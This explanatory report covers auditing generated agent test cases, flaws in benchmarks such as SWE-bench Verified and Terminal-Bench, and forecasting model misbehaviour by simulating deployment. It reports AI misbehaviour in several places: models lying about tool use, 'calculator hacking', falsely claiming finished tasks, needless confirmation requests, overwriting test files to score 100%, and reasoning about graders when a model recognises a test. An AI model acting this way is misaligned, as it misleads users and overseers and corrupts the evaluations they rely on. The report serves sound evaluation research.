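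The same agent attempts each sibling several times, and a judge model decides whether the original mistake has recurred. Each sibling counts only once, no matter how often the mistake occurs in it. The explanation meets the standard for recurring agent behaviour if at least three siblings were tested and the mistake appeared in at least two thirds of them. If the mistake appeared in none, ProbeAgent labels the failure task-specific.

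Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage within the search budget:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Met the standard for recurring behaviour | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21% met the standard and 51% never recurred. On these figures, a developer who treats a single failure as a general weakness will usually be wrong. One failure is enough to justify adding a regression case, but retraining the agent or warning its users calls for evidence from several siblings.

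A real weakness may not recur in the siblings, so the absence of recurrence is only limited evidence that a failure is task-specific. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one run out of five whenever the trigger is present. With three independent runs per sibling, the mistake has a 49% chance of appearing in a given sibling. With three siblings, the explanation has a 48% chance of meeting the standard and a 13% chance of being labelled task-specific. The model may also have named the wrong trigger, in which case the siblings keep an irrelevant detail and remove the real cause.

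Siblings also help separate the agent's faults from the case's. The recurrence judge looks for the mistake in the trace and doesn't rely on the sibling's checker. When an agent repeats a mistake in several different environments, a defect in the original case is unlikely to be the cause, unless the builder put the same defect in all of them.

### How accurate are automatic auditors?

Several groups have compared automated audits with faults that people found independently. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, give a model the instruction, reference solution, checker and environment of a task in a single prompt. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use an agent that can open the files and, in one mode, read recorded runs. Recall is the share of the known faults that an auditor finds, and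 precision is the share of its findings that match a known fault:

| Auditor | Known faults | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 21 that maintainers fixed in Terminal-Bench 2 | 67% | 58% |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 that experts corrected in BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks | 63% | 50% |
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | The same 24 | 54% | 39% |
| Tu and colleagues, five models together | The same 24 | 83% | Not reported |

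The precision figures are underestimates, since experts miss faults too. All five of Tu and colleagues' models noticed that a reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had missed. When people directly reviewed 56 serious findings from Wang and colleagues, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Low recall is a bigger concern, because a single auditor misses a third or more of the faults that people found, so a clean report doesn't qualify a case as gold data. Pooling five models improves recall and costs under $15 for 50 tasks, but it produced 383 findings for people to sort through.

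An auditor that looks for one kind of fault can do better. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) studied unstated requirements in coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the issue and the tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models objected to 100 of 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict (89%) and to 4 of 94 that appeared sound (4%). At those rates, if 10% of a team's cases had this fault, about 71% of the cases that both models objected to would have it. The real figure may be lower, because the study tested only clear examples.

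The flags are also informative about whether the agent or the case is at fault. The two judge models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so nearly two thirds of their failures were on flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the suspect tests and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more solutions pass. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of these solutions that were correct.

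Running a counterexample is a good way to settle an auditor's claim. Zhang and colleagues had a model read the checkers for 82 tasks, and it reported 723 suspected faults. A second model was told to refute these findings and reject any that were doubtful, which left 158. The researchers turned 70 findings into concrete solutions and ran them against the real checkers. The runs confirmed 36 and refuted two. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks on the researchers' system.

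Judging a single failed run is harder than auditing a case. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that two groups of people agreed on the causes of failures with a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between people and language models, kappa was only 0.19 to 0.32. If a model attributes a failure to the case, that is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to stop counting the failure against the agent.

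### When similar models write, solve and review

Suppose a customer ordered the lamp 35 days ago and received it nine days ago. The policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, but the generator counts from the order date, so its reference solution pays no refund and its checker requires that none be paid. If the same model attempts the case and reviews it, it may well misread the policy in the same way. The case then passes every automatic check, but it fails an agent that correctly refunds 40 dollars.

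In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues use GPT-5.6-sol to build the cases, review them, explain the failures and judge the explanations. The reviewer works in a separate session and doesn't see the builder's conversation, but it probably shares many of the builder's misconceptions. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models', even after allowing for how lenient it was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. Agent cases may differ from medical questions, but a model that reviews cases it built is in a similar position.

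Adding a review by a different model seems to help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may come from the other model being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

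Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability m, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.3, two reviewers would both miss 9% of the faults if their errors were independent, and 30% if they always made the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models that judge the same claims. At that correlation, both reviewers would miss about 14% of the faults. The paper also finds that choosing models from different families lowers the correlation but doesn't remove the blind spot they share.

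## Why should a person review a generated case before it becomes gold data?

Adding more model reviewers can remove mistakes that only some models make, but it can't settle a question that only the shop can answer. Suppose the refund policy doesn't mention the 6-dollar delivery charge. Five models may agree that a customer whose lamp arrived broken should get the charge back, but the shop may have decided otherwise. A checker applies one answer to every agent, so if that answer is wrong, every agent that follows the shop's real practice fails.

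*CoworkerBench* provides some evidence that models can apply a written standard much better than they can come up with one. Two judge models from different companies, given the written checks for each task, agreed on 178 of 180 gradings. In a separate experiment, five models read transcripts without the checks and decided whether the agent had handled its workday well. Four rejected only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed the checks. The fifth rejected 69%, but it also rejected 30% of the runs that had passed. The two experiments used different runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

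A person should review generated cases mainly because someone who knows the policy, or can ask its owner, has the authority to decide the correct outcome, such as how much to refund. A model can only predict that decision. Reviewers who can do neither don't have this advantage, and people also overlook faults, sometimes more often than models do.

### How a few invalid cases distort the results

Suppose a share q of the cases is invalid and fails every agent, and an agent fails a share f of the others. Its observed failure rate is then

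(1 − q)f + q.

If q is 5%, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% appears to fail 6.9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% appears to fail 8.8% of the time. The second agent fails twice as often as the first but appears to fail only about a quarter more often. The gap in percentage points hardly changes (1.9 instead of 2), so the cases can still show which agent is better, but not that it fails half as often or that either one is good enough. Even a perfect agent would appear to fail 5% of the time, so a team that released only agents with a measured failure rate below 5% could never release one.

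Cases that pass every agent affect the average much less. If 5% of the cases passed every agent, a true failure rate of 4% would appear as 3.8%. But such cases are dangerous in a release gate, a set of cases that an agent has to pass before customers can use it, because they can let a harmful agent through.

To find out how good the agent is, the shop has to find the invalid cases and repair or remove them. Estimating their share from a sample and subtracting their effect would be too imprecise. If the shop reviews 150 randomly chosen cases and finds eight invalid ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 10.2%. An agent with an observed failure rate of 6.9% might then fail 4.3% of the valid cases, or none of them.

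The formula also assumes that all agents are equally likely to fail an invalid case, which isn't always true. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't mentioned in the problem, but the model had learned it from the project's release notes. Such a case gives an advantage to any model that saw the original fix in training.

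### SWE-bench Verified: reviewed by people and still faulty

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows both what human review can achieve and how much it can miss. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened problems from the original SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with care. Three of them then rated each problem on two questions:

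- Is the description of the issue too vague for a fair test?
- Do the tests reject valid solutions?

Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or 3 meant the problem was unfit for use. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a problem.

This strict rule removed 68.3% of the problems. The developers objected to the description in 38.3% of all the problems reviewed and to the tests in 61.1%. In one problem, a user reported that a program ignored a setting. The test passed only if the program gave a warning in the exact words that the project's maintainers had agreed on later, in a discussion the agent couldn't see. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the 500 problems that OpenAI kept. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from removing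 hard problems.

The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were flawed, largely because three people had checked each one. In February 2026, OpenAI reassessed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the set would be flawed, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate. In one flawed problem, the original code change had fixed three separate issues and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

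The first reviewers had let all of these through, even though any one reviewer could have rejected a problem. One likely reason is that in August 2024 the best agents still failed most of the problems, so a failure gave little reason to suspect the tests. By 2026, repeated failures by a strong model were a good sign that a case was faulty. Developers should therefore expect to review a set again as agents improve.

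OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public problems, as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that set. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents examined each problem and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the set). In the other, five software engineers examined each problem and formed their own opinions before reading the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

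Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had cleared. The best models had already scored 80.3%. If every broken problem had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above 66%, so many of the broken problems must have accepted some solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Faults in other agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known mistakes into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers reporting, such as whether the developers disclose known flaws and estimate their effect. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular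 benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven and with reporting in all ten. The damage was sometimes large:

- SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the tasks.
- In OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points.
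- CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, gave credit for one kind of database attack if a delay command appeared in the log, even if the database had never executed it. This raised measured success by 32.5 points.

More recent benchmarks have similar problems. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted checks and attempts to cheat before release, but *Benchmarks as Software* reports faults in 28 of the 89. Repairing them changed agents' scores by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, although the overall order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. In five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after the maintainers corrected the checker. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark, and confirmed checker faults in 27 of them by running solutions.

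These audits used different methods, and some started from suspicious cases, so they don't give a typical fault rate. But fault rates well above the 5% in the calculation are evidently common, even in sets that people have already reviewed.

### A review protocol

The procedure below combines steps that several of these groups use. Automatic checks should come first, so that nobody spends an hour reviewing a case whose reference solution fails. In the example, the customer ordered a lamp 35 days ago and received it nine days ago, and the generator wrongly counted the 30-day refund period from the order date.

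1. Solve the case before seeing the answer. The reviewer gets only the instruction, the environment and the tools, and writes down what the agent should do. Here the reviewer writes "refund 40 dollars".
2. Check the expected outcome against the policy. The reviewer now opens the reference solution and the checker, finds that both require no refund, and looks up the clause that decides the matter. It says 30 days after delivery.
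3. Try a different valid solution and a tempting wrong one. The reviewer runs both through the checker. A valid alternative might find the order through the customer's name, and a wrong one might refund the bookcase as well.
4. Judge realism. The reviewer considers whether a customer would write this message and whether the shop's records could look like this.
5. Accept, repair or reject. The reviewer corrects the reference solution and the checker, reruns the automatic checks, and records the clause that supports the new outcome.

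The first step takes the most time, but good evidence supports it. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks in finance, law and other fields from public documents. One model writes a reference answer, a second works out the answer from the same evidence without seeing the first, and a third compares the two. To test whether this was worthwhile, the researchers took 133 defects that the comparison had exposed and asked a model only to inspect the faulty answers, followed by a second inspection with the first report available. The inspections identified 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. They did worst when the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. Such an answer is internally consistent, so nothing looks wrong until someone works through the evidence and reaches the other answer.

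That experiment used models and included only defects that re-solving had found, so the exact figures may not apply to people. But people also seem to be influenced by answers they have seen. Human reviewers in *CoworkerBench* agreed with the judge model on 93.1% of its rulings before they saw them and on 96.3% afterwards. Some may have corrected their own mistakes, and others may have deferred to the judge.

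A reviewer has to compare the checker with the written rule, because a wrong rule can look sensible in code. Xiao and Cai found a scheduling task in which the instructions allowed at most one hour between consecutive requests, while the checker allowed 24. A checker may also require more than the instruction does. This was the problem in nine of the 12 cases where experts confirmed a fault in the VADE finance tasks. An audit that leaves out the tests, as the audit of SessionFarmer's tasks did, can't find either kind of fault.

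Sometimes the policy gives no answer. The policy's owner then has to make a decision and put it where the agent can read it, or the developer has to drop the case. Xiao and Cai show why the reviewer shouldn't guess. They found 279 groups of cases with identical inputs but opposite labels in PolicyGuardBench, where the labels record whether an agent's actions broke a policy. At least one label in each group must be wrong or depend on missing information, but the inputs aren't enough to tell which.

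The wrong solution in the third step should be one that an agent might try. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route.

Repairs to a case also need to be checked. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that some proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench treated only the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern until a particular answer passed. *ARE-bench* uses a stricter process. An agent attempts the task, and the person who wrote the task examines every item the agent failed. The task goes on to a second person only if each failure concerns a fair requirement that the agent really missed. Otherwise, the writer revises the task and runs it again.

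### Two reviewers and how to report their agreement

Looking up a refund period leaves little room for opinion, but deciding whether a case is realistic or fairly scored calls for judgement. Two people who judge the same cases often agree that most are sound and disagree about which ones aren't. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a set of computer tasks based on first-person video, two reviewers each accepted 38 of 40 tasks. They had doubts about different ones, so four tasks received one objection each. The other two sets show much the same pattern:

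| Reviewed set | Question | Same answer | Kappa | Cases doubted by both, out of those doubted by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoworkerBench*, 99 tasks | Is the situation realistic? | 85.9% | 0.22 | 3 of 17 |
| Chen and colleagues, 186 finance tasks | Does the task have a substantive problem? | 94.1% | 0.40 | 4 of 15 |
| *EgoUseBench*, 40 tasks | Is the task acceptable? | 90% | −0.05 | 0 of 4 |

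Percent agreement alone makes these reviews look more reliable than they were, because two people who accept nearly every case will nearly always agree. Kappa corrects for this, and the kappa calculated from the published counts for *EgoUseBench* indicates agreement slightly worse than chance. The last column is the easiest to interpret, and a team should report it along with the other two.

Reviewers can agree much more often when they apply explicit rules. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tests agents on patient records, two clinical reviewers gave the same label to 22 of 24 cases, with a kappa of 0.875. The paper limits its conclusion to the rules tested, because 24 selected cases can't validate the whole release.

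When two reviewers disagree about a case, someone should re-examine it rather than settle it by vote. One of the two finance reviewers re-examined the 15 tasks that either had flagged and confirmed faults in 12. Only four of the 15 had objections from both reviewers, so requiring two objections would have left at least eight faulty tasks in the set. Single objections usually aren't slips of attention, either. When *CoworkerBench* reviewers saw two runs of the same task, they gave the same answer about its realism in 195 of 196 cases.

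### The case against reviewing everything by hand

Human review is slow. Two annotators complete each *OSWorld 2.0* task, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If the mean is similar, the two annotators need roughly 350 hours in total for all 108 tasks, not counting time spent discussing disagreements. For *CoworkerBench*, researchers reviewed 510 candidates, spent at least two weeks revising the most promising ones, and kept 100.

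Some sets may expire before they justify the effort of human review, which is why Meta's researchers automated REAP's checks. A case can also break after it has been reviewed. Of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 broke because a software package, website or other outside resource changed after the release, which no earlier review could have caught.

People also miss faults that are present from the start. In *CoworkerBench*, two people had already reviewed each task when an auditing agent reported 367 possible faults, and a quality-control team upheld 209 of them. Wang and colleagues used an auditing agent that reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, though the true share may be lower because people didn't confirm all of its serious findings. Wang and colleagues argue that more human annotation won't solve the problem, because the experts who write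 tasks take important context for granted and generalists lack the expertise to notice what is missing.

Models can match experts at finding faults. Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review 50 of the finance tasks. Both models found all five faults that the experts had found, but Claude Fable 5.2 also raised nine false alarms and GPT-6 Astra raised seven. The models were scored against the experts' findings, so this comparison couldn't have shown a model doing better than the experts. Chen and colleagues recommend using models as a first screen and having an expert check whatever the models flag.

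It makes sense to have models check cases first, but a person who reads only the flagged cases will miss some faults. *Benchmarks as Software* describes a trial in which people reviewed 34 tasks from other benchmarks, whether or not an automated workflow had flagged them. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. The reviewers also found faults that the workflow had missed, including an incorrect reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Both faults are serious in gold data, and a case with either one would still run normally.

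### How much review does each use need?

The right amount of review depends on what a wrong case would cost:

| Use | Review |
|---|---|
| Looking for new kinds of failure | None beforehand, but a person reads the failures before anyone acts on them |
| Estimating an average, or comparing agents that differ widely | A random sample of cases, with the fault rate and its margin of error reported alongside the score |
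| Gold data, regression cases and release gates | Every case, with the full protocol and two reviewers where judgement matters |

A shop that generates 1,000 refund cases to look for unfamiliar failures can tolerate many bad ones, because each wastes only the few minutes it takes to read. If the shop uses the same cases to decide whether to release an agent, the bad ones could block a good agent or let a dangerous one through.

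For the middle row, Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling to estimate the effect of faults that developers can't remove. If a random sample of 150 cases contains no faults, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 2%, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for a sample of n cases with no faults, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 cases and a limit of 5% requires about 60. One fault in the 150 cases raises the limit to 3.1%, and three faults raise it to 5.1%.

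Finding no errors in a small sample can be falsely reassuring. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, for example, found no scoring errors in 24 WorkArena failures, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

The limit also applies only to faults that the reviewers can recognise. If they miss 30% of the faults they encounter, a clean sample of 150 allows a fault rate of up to 2.8%. The limit covers only the batch they sampled, so reviewers need a new sample when the prompt or generator model changes.

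Even when reviewers find no faults in a random sample, any case they haven't read could still be faulty. If the shop reviews 150 of its 1,000 refund cases and finds no faults, as many as 18 of the other 850 could plausibly be faulty. When an agent fails one of those 850, someone still has to read the case before blaming the agent.

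## How well do results on generated cases predict behaviour in use?

A test set in which every case is sound can still give a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent fails in use. Suppose 1% of the lamp shop's requests involve two orders at once, and the agent mishandles 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. A test set with 500 requests of each kind gives a failure rate of about 10%. The true rate is

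0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%.

The test set contains 50 times too many two-order requests.

If the shop knows how common each kind of request is, it can weight the failure rates accordingly, as RealClawBench does with pass rates. The weighted estimate is still uncertain because the agent rarely fails ordinary requests. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 ordinary cases fails, in which case the estimate would be about 0.2%. Weighting also corrects only the mix of requests, not differences in how clearly they are written. If the generated two-order requests are clearer than the ones customers write, the agent will fail a smaller share of them than it would in use.

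Unlike generated cases, a random sample of real conversations has users' own wording and includes each kind of request about as often as it occurs in use.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI uses such samples to forecast how a new model will behave before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

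1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a judge model label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
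5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method needs no reference solutions or hand-written cases. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and invented tool results. It left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the main results provide little evidence about long agent tasks.

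Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses Challenging Prompts, a test set OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The set resembles a regression suite built from failed sessions, so the comparison helps show whether such a suite can predict failure rates. Scores on the set are far higher than real failure rates, so the researchers used three earlier models to work out how the two were related in each category. The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

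### How good were the forecasts?

When a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Part of that gap comes from extremism, where no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so the set wrongly predicted no change in all three cases. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. The extremism result is still a fair criticism of a fixed test set, because the set missed a rise in the real rate from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

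Predicting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
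| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

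Overall, simulation did not predict better than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that simulation was better). Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer can't know in advance which categories they will be. Simulation was closer in only three of the other nine.

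Simulation gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories where both were available (p = 0.047). This result is less secure than it looks because the researchers found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made that baseline stronger. The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts is also a slight weakness. The researchers registered one set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were all retrospective.

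On this evidence, simulation is useful for predicting whether a behaviour will soon become more or less common, but it does not yet give a dependable estimate of the new rate.

Auditing simulated replies can also reveal behaviours that no existing test covers. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was easy to find because it was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

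### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations change. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Let r(X) be the real rate for a new model X, and r(X → Y) the simulated rate when X continues conversations that people had with model Y. Then

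r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → X) / r(X)] × [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)].

The first factor is the environment error. Both rates come from the same model and conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation, for example from a simulated search tool that behaves differently from the real one. The second factor is the prompt-distribution error, which comes from using the old model's conversations instead of the new one's. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that either is small.

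Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but they can't sample conversations that haven't happened yet. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median environment error is down to a factor of 1.2.

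According to the same document, however, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, which makes those forecasts much less valuable.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that errors common to both would cancel. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On Challenging Prompts, the failure rate in the same category was roughly a hundred times as high and fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, although a difference this small could easily be chance.

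Changes in what people ask can matter as much as a change of model. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, but even these can be misleading. For example, a shop that uses December's messages to forecast January's could underestimate how many customers will ask about returning unwanted presents.

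### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

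Forecasts made with WildChat were worse than those made with recent private data, but still informative. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some forecasts were much further off than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which covered five models, the worst 5% were off by more than a factor of about 11.

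Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge made little difference, which matters because outside evaluators usually can't see that reasoning. Across the categories of misaligned behaviour in the main study, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, and the increase was not statistically significant.

WildChat was much less useful for agents. Six of the tracked behaviours are closely connected with agent work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they include few situations in which an agent would misreport its work.

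Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models appeared in a published comparison based on Petri's invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal a tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's average scores mostly reflect everyday faults. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, which could account for much of the agreement.

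### Simulating tools and users

An agent's session is harder to replay than a chat, because the data its tools read has usually changed since. A developer can't safely run an unreleased agent on the live systems instead, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to play the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

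- the original session, so that a repeated call can get the same result, including any temporary failure,
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands,
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results,
- read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 then compared the real end of each session with a simulated one and picked the one it judged real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

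That result shows that one detector could no longer tell the difference, and a better one might. A realistic tool result can also be wrong. For example, a simulated refund tool might confirm a payment that the real tool would have refused, and the agent would then respond to something that could never have happened. The researchers' other check is more relevant to forecasting. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real sessions.

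OpenAI then used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly all of this misbehaviour is minor. Williams and colleagues don't report how the agent forecasts compared with later use, so the evidence is weaker for simulating agents than for simulating chats. OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

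Many agent tests also need a simulated user, which introduces further errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, which also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. The scores from the programs that graded the tasks were unrelated to how people rated the quality of the service.

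*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were unreliable stand-ins for real ones. The simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. The lamp shop's pass rate is probably too high if it was measured with a polite simulated customer.

### What does it mean if a model recognises a test?

A model may also behave differently because of evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell that a case isn't real. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed the model a complete record and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour and, separately, for any reasoning about graders or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

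| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Remarks on being tested for good behaviour | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
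| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The model classified each group of traditional tests as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the time. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

These figures don't show that the model behaved differently in the tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. A model that can identify a test when asked may do the task without ever considering whether it is a test. GPT-5.2, for example, could nearly always identify the mathematics problems as a test, but it seldom reasoned about how they would be graded.

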